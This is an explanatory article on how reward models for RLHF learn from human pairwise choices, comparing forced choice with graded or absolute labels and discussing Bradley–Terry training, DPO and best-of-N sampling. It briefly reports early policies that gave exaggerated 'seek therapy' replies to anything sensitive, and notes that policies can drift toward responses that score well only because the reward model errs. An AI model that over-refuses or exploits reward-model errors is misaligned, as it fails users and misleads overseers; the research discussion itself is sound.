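# Choosing between two poor responses, or recording how far each falls short: human feedback for reward models

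## How a reward model learns from choices between two responses

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to give responses that people judge to be good. Nobody can write a formula that scores any answer to any request, so developers ask people. Usually, a person called an annotator reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one. Developers use thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any response a single number, its reward. They then train the language model to produce responses with high rewards.

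In a forced choice, an annotator must pick the better of two responses and cannot declare a tie or reject both. The choice is relative, so the winner of two bad responses gets the same label as an excellent response that wins its comparison. Researchers disagree about how much information this loses and whether the loss matters in practice. Some would rather have annotators record how far each response falls short of one they would accept. Much of the disagreement depends on how the reward model uses the label.

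### From a prompt to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), divides the standard process into three stages. The process starts with a pretrained model, which has learned to predict the next word across a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, people write good responses to a set of prompts (the requests users type), and the model learns to imitate them. The next stage trains the reward model. The fine-tuned model generates two or more responses to each new prompt, annotators say which they prefer, and the reward model learns to predict those preferences. The reward model is usually a language model itself, but developers replace its final layer, which predicts words, with one that outputs a single number.

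Reinforcement learning comes last. At this point the literature calls the language model a policy, because it amounts to a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy in small steps so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers also subtract a penalty that grows as the policy departs from the fine-tuned model it started as. For a prompt x and a response y, the quantity the policy maximizes is

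r(x, y) − β log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

where r is the reward model's score, π is the policy, π₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy can wander off into responses that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them.

No annotator reads the responses while the policy is being trained. The reward model's score is the only signal of quality the policy receives, so the policy can learn something the annotators' labels left out only if the reward model has inferred it.

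Preference data has two other common uses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method of the same name (DPO) that trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO replaces the reward with the log of the ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the starting model's. Best-of-N sampling leaves the policy unchanged. It generates N responses to a prompt and gives the user the one that the reward model scores highest.

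### The Bradley–Terry formula and its loss

Turning choices into scores requires an assumption about how the two relate. Most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward, and that the chance of an annotator preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

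P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The logistic function σ turns any difference in reward, d, into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, a difference of one unit gives 0.731, two units give 0.881 and five units give 0.993. The model allows for disagreement among annotators because it treats each choice as a weighted coin toss.

The reward model trains by making the choices in the dataset as probable as possible under this formula. For a single pair, that means reducing the loss

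loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

with the natural logarithm. A reward model that gives both responses the same score has a loss of 0.693. If it already scores the winner one unit higher, the loss falls to 0.313, and if it has the pair the wrong way round by one unit, the loss is 1.313.

Training lowers the loss in small steps. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) gives the gradient for each step. The step pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down in proportion to 1 − σ(d), where d is the winner's current lead. This is the probability the reward model gave to the choice the annotator did not make. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.269 when the winner leads by one, and close to zero when the winner is far ahead. If training could adjust the two scores directly, starting from 2 and 1, a step of size 0.1 would move the winner up to 2.027 and the loser down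 to 0.973.

In practice, one network produces both scores, so training cannot change them independently. Xie and colleagues found that the size of an update also depends on how differently the network represents the two responses. A refusal and a harmful answer have very different representations and produce a large update. Two nearly identical pieces of code, one of which contains a fatal bug, produce a small one, even when the reward model is equally wrong about both pairs. This difference in update size has little to do with how good the responses are. Reweighting the pairs to cancel it raised accuracy by more than 5% on the reasoning part of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

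Training on each label raises the winner's score relative to the loser's, even when the winner is already ahead. Disagreement among annotators stops the lead from growing. If 73.1% of annotators prefer A and the rest prefer B, the effects of their labels cancel out when A leads by one unit, and the gap stays there.

People's choices may not arise from hidden scores, and Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) start from the data instead in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* They argue that a set of choices encodes the probability that one response beats the other, for each prompt and each pair that annotators compared. If some set of scores can reproduce those probabilities, Bradley–Terry training will find those scores given enough data. If none can, as when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, training finds the scores that come closest.

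### Four things a label could record

Suppose a user asks for a summary of a document, and a complete summary would cover eight points, each worth one unit of reward. In the first pair of responses, one covers two points and the other covers one. In the second pair, they cover eight and seven. Assume the reward model already scores all four responses correctly, and the annotator picks the fuller summary in each pair.

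| | Pair one | Pair two |
|---|---|---|
| Points covered | 2 and 1 | 8 and 7 |
| Label | the fuller summary is better | the fuller summary is better |
| Predicted probability of that label | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Loss | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| Upward force on the winner's score | 0.269 | 0.269 |
| Points missing | 6 and 7 | 0 and 1 |

The label, the probability, the loss and the force are the same in both columns. The columns differ only in how many points the summaries cover, which is what a user would care about. Training still raises the score of the summary that covers two of the eight points with the same force as the score of the complete one.

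An annotator looking at either pair could have recorded four things. The first is the direction, which is whether one response is better than the other and which one. The second is the margin, the difference in quality between the two responses, which is one point in both pairs. The third is the shortfall, which is how far a single response is from the desired output, meaning the response the annotator would accept as fully meeting the request. The shortfalls are 6 and 7 in pair one, and 0 and 1 in pair two. The fourth is the content of the fault, meaning which points are missing.

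A forced choice records only which response is better, not by how much. In a third pair, one summary might cover 8 points and the other 1. The annotator's label would again be "the fuller summary is better", though the margin is now seven points.

Many labels together can partly make up for this. If a thousand annotators judged the 8-and-1 pair, Bradley–Terry predicts that about 999 of them would choose the fuller summary, compared with 731 for the 8-and-7 pair, so a larger margin produces more agreement. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found some evidence for this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They checked how often annotators' choices matched the reward model's ranking at each size of score difference. For a model trained only on judgements of helpfulness, the results were very close to the formula's predictions. In practice,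 though, developers seldom buy more than one label per pair, so the reward model has to estimate the degree of agreement from single labels on many similar pairs.

Adding more annotators would not reveal how far each response falls short, because a thousand of them would split 731 to 269 on each pair. Comparisons across the pairs would help somewhat if all four responses summarized the same document. Annotators would almost always choose the 7-point summary over the 2-point one, and the reward model would learn that pair one scores about six points lower than pair two. The comparisons still would not show whether the best of the four summaries was complete or missing half of what the user needed, because adding a constant to every reward for a prompt leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged.

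Other branches of reinforcement learning do use a reward that measures shortfall. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) sorts learned rewards by whether they come from demonstrations, goals or preferences. When the designer can specify the goal, such as a position a robot should reach, the reward can be the negative of the distance to it. On that scheme the summaries in pair one would earn −6 and −7, and those in pair two 0 and −1. The difference within each pair is still one, so these rewards fit the annotators' choices as well as the original ones do. They also fix where zero is, which the choices cannot do. The goal and the distance are hard to define for a piece of writing, because nobody has a list of eight points to count.

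Neither a number nor a choice can show what is wrong with a response. For example, two summaries may each cover two points, but different ones. A reward model can learn which points matter only from many pairs in which one response includes a given point and the other leaves it out.

### Where the pairwise label came from

Researchers first applied learning from human preferences to simulated robots and Atari games. Its use in language models owes much to an OpenAI project on summarizing Reddit posts. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries, trained a reward model on them with the loss given above, and optimized a policy against it with PPO. Readers preferred summaries from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger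 that was trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

The annotators in that project rated each comparison on a nine-point scale for how confident they were that one summary was better, but the loss used only which summary won. Stiennon and colleagues used the confidence ratings to select clear cases for checking their reward models. They also found that dropping the low-confidence labels from training reduced accuracy, so those labels were useful, but less so than the confident ones. They usually collected one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons, although taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

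OpenAI wrote in *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, its account of the project for general readers, that it was exploring feedback "beyond binary comparisons", including demonstrations, edits that improve a response, and explanations of why one response is better than another.

InstructGPT, the 2022 successor, extended the method from summaries to requests of every kind. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses at a time. They split each ranking into pairs, six for four responses and 36 for nine, and trained the reward model on these pairs with the same loss. Annotators preferred the output of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. InstructGPT became the default model for OpenAI's paying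 developers in January 2022, which OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes as the first time the company had applied its alignment research to its product.

The appendix to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* shows that annotators first scored the quality of each response on its own from 1 to 7. They also filled in further labels, including yes-or-no answers on whether the response failed to follow the instruction, made up facts or gave harmful advice. They then ranked the responses and were encouraged to mark ties. The score roughly measures how far a response falls short, and the yes-or-no answers roughly record what is wrong with it. OpenAI used both to evaluate finished models, but the reward model's loss used only the ranking.

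Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built their assistant from live conversations. At each turn a crowdworker saw two replies and chose one to continue with. The dataset had about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and another 44,000 from sessions in which the crowdworker tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. Responses in those sessions therefore got worse and worse, which the researchers thought was "likely not ideal for teaching good behavior".

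Crowdworkers could also state how strong their preference was. Bai and colleagues threw out the comparisons with the weakest preferences and treated the rest as binary choices of equal weight, with no ties. When they later tested the reward model for gender bias, they compared differences between scores because the scores themselves "are not directly meaningful".

### How developers collect preference data now

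Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports, in a 2026 account of data collection, that the most common format is still a graded scale between two responses, running from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Annotators can record a tie only if the scale has an odd number of steps. Developers commonly reduce the answer to a binary signal before training the reward model. Some products gather choices from their users, and many put a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down beside a single response, which records something about that response on its own. Some formats also let annotators reject both responses.

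Human labels are expensive. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at around $500,000 for weekly batches over about six weeks, and the buyer will end up discarding some of the data. Outsiders know little about how the leading companies collect labels, including what share come from people. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists recent public datasets whose labels come from majority votes among several annotators, from a single annotator, from upvotes on social media, from people and AI working together, and from AI judges.

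An AI judge is a language model that replaces the human annotator. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) is typical of current research: a large open model scores the responses, the scores determine the winner of each pair, and the pairs are then used for DPO or to train a Bradley–Terry reward model. Training uses only which response won, not the scores. AI judges are cheap, but *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that their preferences among long answers with references differed substantially from people's. In some of the data, the AI judges responded to superficial features such as the length of the answer or the year of a cited work.

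In mathematics and programming, where software can check an answer, developers can reward the policy for correct answers instead of using preferences. Liu and colleagues regard this as a complement to human feedback, since a checker cannot assess tone, safety or helpfulness. Pairwise labels remain standard for everything a checker cannot assess, and the response that wins a comparison may still be bad. Lambert says the chosen response is often only better than the alternatives shown, and may be merely "less incorrect". In his view, a model can still learn from a comparison in which every response is wrong, if the label is sound.

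## The case for asking annotators only to choose

Defenders of forced choice can admit that it does not record how far each response falls short. They argue that annotators choose more reliably than they make more detailed judgements, and that training the policy does not require most of the missing information.

### Recognizing a good response without writing one

The argument is older than chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train simulated robots to do things that people can recognize but cannot demonstrate, such as a backflip by a one-legged robot. Few people could steer the robot's joints through a backflip, and it is hard to write a formula for a good one. Instead, people chose the better of two clips, each one or two seconds long. The robot learned to flip and land upright from 900 choices, made in less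 than an hour. Contractors working on the project's other tasks typically took three to five seconds per choice.

Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. Two annotators may agree that one clip is better than another while one of them scores the better clip 6 and the other scores it 8. Annotators do not need to share a scale to make a choice, although the reliability of choices and ratings of text still has to be measured. When a program that knew the true reward stood in for the annotator, a reward model that learned from the program's choices also did much better on the robot tasks than one that learned from the true totals. The researchers thought this was because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari games, neither kind of label was consistently better.

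For text, the alternative to choosing is often to have annotators write the response themselves. Liu and colleagues point out that comparing two responses is often much easier than composing an ideal one, and that qualities such as tone and politeness do not have a single correct answer to imitate. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that many members of the Meta team building these open chat models at first preferred written answers, because they contain more information than a choice. But when the team checked 180 examples by hand, answers from a model trained on the annotators' answers were often as good as the annotators' own. The team stopped at 27,540 written examples and went on to collect more than 1.4 million comparisons. In the team's view, a model that imitates people can get no better than the best writers among them, while people can judge writing that is better than their own.

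This is a good argument against asking for ideal answers, and a fairly good one against asking for scores, but it does not rule out every label that records more than a choice. Someone who can recognize a good backflip can also see when neither clip contains one. Similarly, Meta's annotators recorded in the safety data whether both responses were safe, only the preferred one was, or neither was, and they did not need to write a safe answer to do so.

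People also miss some faults. Bai and colleagues did not expect their crowdworkers to check many facts, and found that the workers often preferred responses with broken web links. The same workers would probably have made the same mistake when rating responses, so this counts against relying on recognition in general and does not favour ratings over choices.

### Why some developers forbid ties

Annotators who are allowed to answer "about the same" can use that answer to get through difficult pairs quickly. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA removed it, saying they wanted to reduce "sitting-on-the-fence behavior" and encourage annotators to look more closely at differences, even minor ones. Annotators first rated each response on five-point scales. They then picked one of six options ranging from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better",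 with no midpoint, and explained their preference in writing.

The results give the idea some support. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases. When they had to choose, they could see differences that the five-point scale had hidden. However, no comparison group had a tie option, so the study did not test the effect of forbidding ties. Annotators might have reported many of the same preferences with that option.

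Many of the forced answers were also of no use for training. The team assigned each pair to between three and five annotators and averaged the three most similar answers. It dropped 22% of pairs because the annotators disagreed about which response was better and the average rounded to zero. It dropped another 10% because the annotators' answers were too far apart. A near-tie shows up as a split vote when several annotators judge a pair, but with the more common single annotator it gets the same label as a firm judgement. Meta's annotators had to choose but could mark the choice as "negligibly better" or "unsure". On safety pairs, Meta's safety reward model predicted 55% of the choices marked this way, when guessing would give 50%, and 94% of those marked "significantly better".

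Forced labels on tied pairs may do little harm. If annotators break ties at random, about half the labels go each way, and the reward model correctly learns to score the two responses about equally. This wastes some labelling effort but does not bias the scores. The harm is greater if annotators break ties by length or polish, because the reward model will then learn to reward those qualities. Christiano and colleagues allowed ties and counted each one as half a vote for each clip. They considered ties informative as long as they were not too common.

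Wang and colleagues wanted annotators to look harder at pairs that seemed equally good, but did not ask this for pairs that were equally bad. If a pair was so poor that picking a winner would be pointless, annotators could give a seventh answer, "Neither response is valid", instead of choosing. The team did not train its reward models on those answers.

### Why a policy can do without absolute quality

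Even if annotators could measure absolute quality perfectly, the measurements might not change the policy. This follows from the penalized reward that reinforcement learning maximizes, on average, over the policy's own responses to a prompt:

r(x, y) − β log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

where π₀ is again the starting policy and β the strength of the penalty. To find the policy that does best, define

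π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log [ π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

Substituting this for r in the first expression removes π₀ and leaves

β log Z(x) − β log [ π(y | x) / π*(y | x) ]

The first term does not depend on the policy. The average of the second logarithm over the policy's responses is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π from π*, which is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore π*, which is the starting policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r / β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

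Adding a constant b(x) to the reward of every response to the prompt multiplies each response's weight by exp(b(x) / β), and multiplies Z(x) by the same factor. The two factors cancel, so the best policy does not change. Best-of-N sampling does not depend on the constant either, because adding the same amount to N scores does not change which is highest.

Annotators' choices cannot reveal this constant, but as *Direct Preference Optimization* points out, the policy does not need it.

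Some recent training methods use only differences between rewards. In a Google DeepMind project, *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained the policy on the reward model's estimate of the probability that one response beats another, minus one half. Adding a constant to both rewards doesn't change this signal. Earlier methods that collected choices during training collapsed after some number of batches. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number to every training signal, but developers can set that number without asking annotators.

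A similar result appears in a paper that argues against forced choice. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, rank policies by mean reward, which weights the reward of each response by its probability and adds up the results over all prompts. They treat the penalty as a limit on which policies are available. According to their Theorem A.2, two reward functions r₁ and r₂ rank all policies identically if, and only if,

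r₁(x, y) = a · r₂(x, y) + b(x)

where a is a single positive number for all prompts and b(x) can differ from one prompt to the next. One direction is easy to see. A policy's probabilities for a prompt add up to one, so b(x) adds the same amount to every policy's mean reward, and multiplying all the totals by a positive number keeps them in order. The proof of the other direction uses blends of policies. The mean reward of an equal blend of two policies lies halfway between theirs, whichever reward function is in use. If both functions rank every policy and every blend identically, one set of totals must be a straight-line function of the other. Within a prompt, r₁ − a · r₂ must then be the same for every response, or moving probability between responses would break that relation.

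The multiplier a matters more than b(x). When β is fixed, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so the policy moves further from its starting point. Developers can correct for that by adjusting β. But doubling the rewards on only some prompts changes how policies rank, and the paper's impossibility theorem concerns trade-offs between prompts.

The eight-point example shows the cancellation and its limit. Suppose the four summaries are of the same document, the starting policy produces them equally often, and β is 1. The table lists three sets of rewards, with each reward followed by how often the best policy would produce that summary.

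| Points covered | Reward = points covered | Reward = minus points missing | Each pair scored on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 (72.9%) | 0 (72.9%) | 2 (36.6%) |
| 7 | 7 (26.8%) | −1 (26.8%) | 1 (13.4%) |
| 2 | 2 (0.2%) | −6 (0.2%) | 2 (36.6%) |
| 1 | 1 (0.1%) | −7 (0.1%) | 1 (13.4%) |

Measuring the shortfall instead of the points covered subtracts eight from every reward and leaves the policy unchanged. If the policy could produce only the two poor summaries, it would produce the fuller one 73.1% of the time with either set of rewards. Knowing that six points were missing would not help, because the policy could not produce a better summary.

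In the last column, annotators have compared the summary with a reward of 8 to the one with 7, and the summary with 2 to the one with 1, but never summaries across the two pairs. Rewards of 2 and 1 for both pairs fit their labels just as well as the true rewards, and the resulting policy writes a poor summary half the time. The constant cancels only if it is the same for every response to the prompt, and here the two good summaries are scored six points too low relative to the poor ones.

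A real reward model would probably do better than this, because a single network scores all the responses and may learn from both pairs that covering more points is better. But the labels do not guarantee that it will. The argument that absolute quality is unnecessary assumes that the reward model gets the differences right even for good responses that nobody has compared yet.

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) shows in theory that reward errors among high-quality responses do far more damage than errors among poor ones, because the policy depends exponentially on the reward. The same is true in the example. With the correct rewards in the first column, swapping those of the 8-point and 7-point summaries would lose the user 0.46 points per summary on average, while swapping those of the 2-point and 1-point summaries would lose 0.001. Once the policy can produce something better, the label on a poor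 pair therefore makes little difference, whether it is right or wrong.

### Collecting new pairs as the policy improves

Developers can deal with this by continuing to collect choices during training. As the policy improves, annotators see better pairs, so poor pairs become a problem of the early rounds. When Christiano and colleagues instead gathered all the choices at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but did not try to score, so rallies became very long.

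Bai and colleagues applied the idea to a language model in 2022. They trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its responses, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new policy on the mixture. They repeated this roughly weekly for about five weeks. Their earlier reward models had become less reliable at high scores, and they believed the cause was a lack of data on high-scoring responses.

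To check that the improvement did not come just from more data, Bai and colleagues trained two policies with the same settings on about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons each. One dataset contained only responses from the original model. The other drew equally on the original model, best-of-N sampling and the weekly policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. The quality of the responses may not explain all of this, because the researchers thought their crowdworkers had probably also improved during the project.

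Meta also collected its comparisons in weekly batches and used its latest models to generate the responses. According to *Llama 2*, Meta did this because a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly when the policy starts to produce responses unlike those the reward model was trained on.

The largest reported savings come from updating even more often. Asghari and colleagues updated both models after every 64 choices. Their policy, trained on fewer than 20,000 choices, matched one trained on 200,000 choices between responses from the starting model. New responses account for only part of this saving, because the method also selected pairs that the reward model was uncertain about. The choices came from a larger reward model that Google had trained on human feedback, which was also used to evaluate the results. The saving could be smaller with human annotators, because their choices may not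 follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, as that model's choices do.

Better responses are also harder to tell apart. The final reward model of Bai and colleagues predicted 74% of choices between responses from the original model, 70% of those involving best-of-N sampling, and 67% of those involving the weekly policies. Labels thus become less predictable as the policy improves, just when the distinctions start to matter more. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) propose asking annotators about the uncertain reward differences most relevant to improving the policy.

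Collecting fresh comparisons does not help on prompts for which the policy never produces a good response. The best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by some factor, so a probability of zero stays at zero. A very small probability is not much better in practice. If one summary in 10,000 is complete, a batch of 1,000 pairs has only an 18% chance of containing a complete summary. Annotators would spend almost all their time choosing between incomplete ones, and next week's batch would look much the same unless the policy had learned from other prompts what was missing.

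Pairs in which both responses fail can be common even when developers keep collecting data. In Meta's safety data, for which annotators wrote prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, both responses were unsafe in 35% of pairs.

In Bai and colleagues' work, a lack of good examples led many early policies to give the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as telling users to seek therapy whenever they expressed any displeasure. Crowdworkers had picked the more harmful reply for the harmlessness data, and the weekly updates added nothing to this data. The comparisons taught the policies what to avoid, but after the first turn of a conversation they contained little guidance on how to answer a harmful request thoughtfully. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem. For future work, the researchers planned to have crowdworkers choose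 the best reply instead of the worst. That would still be a forced choice, and it could teach the policy a good answer only if one of the replies was close to good.

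## The case that a forced choice discards needed information

Critics of forced choice make three complaints, each with a different remedy. The label does not record how much better the chosen response is, which annotators could show by grading their preference. It also does not record whether either response is acceptable, which they could show by rating each one or rejecting both. Finally, if every pair contains two poor responses, the labels carry no direct information about good ones. More detailed labels on the same pairs may not fix that, so developers may have to find better responses to compare.

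### How much an improvement matters

Whitfill and Slocum use an example with two policies and three prompts to show how a forced choice loses information about the importance of each improvement. One policy corrects a dangerous error in a medical answer. The second improves the spelling and style of the answers to the other two prompts, so it wins two of the three comparisons. If the medical correction is worth 100 units and each of the other improvements is worth 0.2, the first policy is far better despite winning only one comparison.

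A developer would want all three improvements, but training cannot always achieve them together. The penalty for departing from the starting model and the limits of the network restrict the available policies, so improving the response to one prompt can worsen the response to another. Whitfill and Slocum saw such trade-offs when they tracked 100 held-out comparisons during a DPO run. The overall loss fell, but 27% of the comparisons had a higher loss than at the start.

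Their Theorem 4.1 states that no algorithm that learns only from choices, however many, can pick the developer's most preferred policy for every set of available policies and every preference the developer might have.

The proof needs only two policies, A and B, which behave identically except on two prompts. A gives the better response to prompt 1, and B gives the better response to prompt 2. Imagine two developers who agree about which responses are better but care about the prompts differently:

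| | Developer one | Developer two |
|---|---|---|
| Value of A's advantage on prompt 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Value of B's advantage on prompt 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Label on prompt 1 | A's response is better | A's response is better |
| Label on prompt 2 | B's response is better | B's response is better |
| Preferred policy | A | B |

No algorithm can always pick the right policy, because both developers' annotators would produce the same labels. The algorithm would receive the same dataset and return the same policy to both developers, and one of them would have preferred the other policy.

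The dataset lacks the margin between two responses, measured on a scale that means the same thing on every prompt. Neither developer needs to know whether the better response to prompt 1 is excellent or merely less bad, because a constant added to every reward for a prompt cancels out here too. Whitfill and Slocum propose asking annotators how much they would pay to get the better response, which also records only a difference. Shortfalls on a common scale would supply the margin too, by subtraction, but the theorem gives no reason to want the absolute levels they also record.

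The theorem is also a worst-case result, and it gives no estimate of how often an algorithm would pick the wrong policy or how serious the mistake would be. If training could produce any policy, choices covering every pair would be enough, since the best policy would give the best response to each prompt. Developers can also supply some of the missing information, for instance by giving medical prompts more weight. That would resolve the example in the table, but it would not distinguish a medical pair whose responses differ by a comma from one whose responses differ by a fatal dose.

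### Reading importance from how often a response wins

The theorem assumes that each label is a fixed fact about which response is better. Under the Bradley–Terry model, however, the share of annotators who choose a response reveals how much higher or lower its reward is than the other's. If people's choices worked this way, and one unit of reward were worth the same on every prompt, enough labels would reveal the margins that distinguish the two developers.

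Whitfill and Slocum reply that preference datasets typically contain one label per pair, and a single label does not reveal a share. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast reward modelling with a public chatbot ranking in which 130 models each took part in more than 26,000 comparisons on average. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in only one comparison. This limit matters, but a reward model can mitigate it by pooling evidence from similar pairs. Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness assumptions, a neural network's predicted choice probabilities approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows.

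Pooling cannot help when the true probabilities are misleading. Whitfill and Slocum compare a response that fixes an obvious spelling error with one that replaces dangerous medical advice. Nearly every annotator would choose the better response in both cases, so Bradley–Terry assigns about the same score difference to both improvements.

Sun and colleagues' derivation of the Bradley–Terry formula helps explain why. They assume that each response has a true value and that each annotator judges it with a personal bias. The formula follows if the differences in bias have the same logistic distribution on every pair. But when two responses differ only by an obvious spelling error, annotators' biases hardly affect the choice. The corrected response wins almost every time, so training makes the reward model score it much higher, even though the improvement is tiny.

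Large leads are also hard to tell apart, even if the formula is right. It predicts that about one annotator in 149 will choose the other response when the lead is five units, and about one in 22,000 when the lead is ten. Nobody collects enough labels to distinguish these two rates reliably.

The share of votes still helps predict agreement. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) had a language model cast ten simulated votes on each pair and turned them into a margin, from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous vote. They trained a reward model to score the two responses further apart when the margin was larger. On prompts with several correct answers, the correlation between its predictions and people's estimates of how many users would prefer each response rose from 0.57 to 0.63. But the spelling fix and the medical correction would both get a margin of 1 if the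 votes were unanimous.

Even when the labels contain no errors, score differences can fail to reflect how much the differences between responses matter. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) work out what a reward model learns when the winner of each pair is the best of N responses. In an idealized version, where the loser is a separate random response, the gap between two responses' learned scores depends on how many of the policy's responses fall between them in quality. With N = 2, a response better than 80% of the policy's output scores log 2, or 0.69, higher than one better than 40%, whether the two differ by a typing error or a wrong dose.

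### Whether a response is good enough

Choices between responses determine their rewards only up to an unknown constant for each prompt. This constant cancels out in policy training, but it matters for decisions that require comparing a response with something other than the policy's other responses to the same prompt.

| Decision | Comparison it requires |
|---|---|
| Decline to answer | The best response available against no answer |
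| Hand the conversation to a person | The best response available against the help a person would give |
| Stop generating more responses | The best response so far against a standard of acceptability |
| Tell developers that the model fails on a kind of prompt | The model's usual responses against the same standard |
| Select training data from many prompts | Responses to different prompts against each other |

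Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, argue that a reward model trained on pairs can pick only the "least bad" response when all of them are unacceptable. In their example, a customer-service chatbot's candidate replies all comply with company policy but do not help the customer, so handing over to a human agent would be better than sending any of them. They also suggest that if annotators could reject every response, developers could learn from a high rejection rate that the model generating the responses often cannot produce an acceptable one.

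The constant can change these decisions. Suppose the two pairs in the eight-point example summarize different documents, so that one document has summaries covering eight and seven points and the other has summaries covering two and one. If each summary's reward is the number of points it covers, a rule that rejects rewards below 6 accepts both summaries of the first document and rejects both summaries of the second. But rewards of 0.5 and −0.5 for both pairs fit the annotators' choices just as well. With those rewards, any threshold that accepts the complete summary also accepts the one missing six points.

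*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends adding a calibration layer, which converts scores into probabilities, before using a reward model for safety checks or for routing requests. To learn which scores mean "acceptable", the layer needs examples that someone has judged acceptable or not, and forced choices don't record that judgment. A layer that uses only the score also cannot correct for an offset that varies from prompt to prompt.

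Some of these decisions, such as when to stop generating responses, can be made using relative rather than absolute quality. In *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025) wanted to generate fewer responses than best-of-N sampling does. They estimated the 99th percentile of the rewards for each prompt, because typical rewards varied too widely between prompts for a fixed threshold to work, and stopped when another attempt was unlikely to improve the reward enough to justify generating it. This matched the reward of best-of-N sampling with 15–35% fewer responses on average. The method can detect when the policy is unlikely to do much better, but if nearly all the policy's responses to a prompt are bad, a response at the 99th percentile may be bad too.

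In practice, the constants that reward models learn are not completely arbitrary. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) had six open reward models score four responses to each of 378 prompts, and kept the 30% of responses that each model scored highest. People had rated the responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The selected responses averaged 3.20 to 3.33, depending on the model, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. They then subtracted from each score the average score of other responses to the same prompt, which left the ranking within each prompt unchanged. The average rating of the selected responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

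Three of the six were trained on pairwise preferences, and their selections lost 0.15 to 0.33 points. Their scores therefore contained information about quality across prompts, even though the Bradley–Terry loss does not require it. One likely reason is that a single network scores every prompt, so features that make a response win on one prompt also raise scores on others.

Absolute labels still improved on this. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models to match the average rating of the responses to each prompt, and compared them with otherwise identical models that lacked this target. At the larger of two sizes, the target raised the average rating of the selected responses by 0.12 points, but lowered accuracy in ranking responses to the same prompt from 76.1% to 75.3%. A developer who tested only that accuracy would have chosen the model that selected lower-rated responses.

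A forced choice can sometimes teach a reward model when declining is better, without any fixed zero, if annotators prefer "I don't know" to a bad answer. This depends on recognizing that the answer is bad. In one test by Bai and colleagues, reward models scored a confident explanation of US presidential elections much higher than an admission of ignorance, although the explanation got the number of electors wrong. The researchers had written the wrong answer, and they thought the reward models may have failed because the models had been trained only on responses written by language models.

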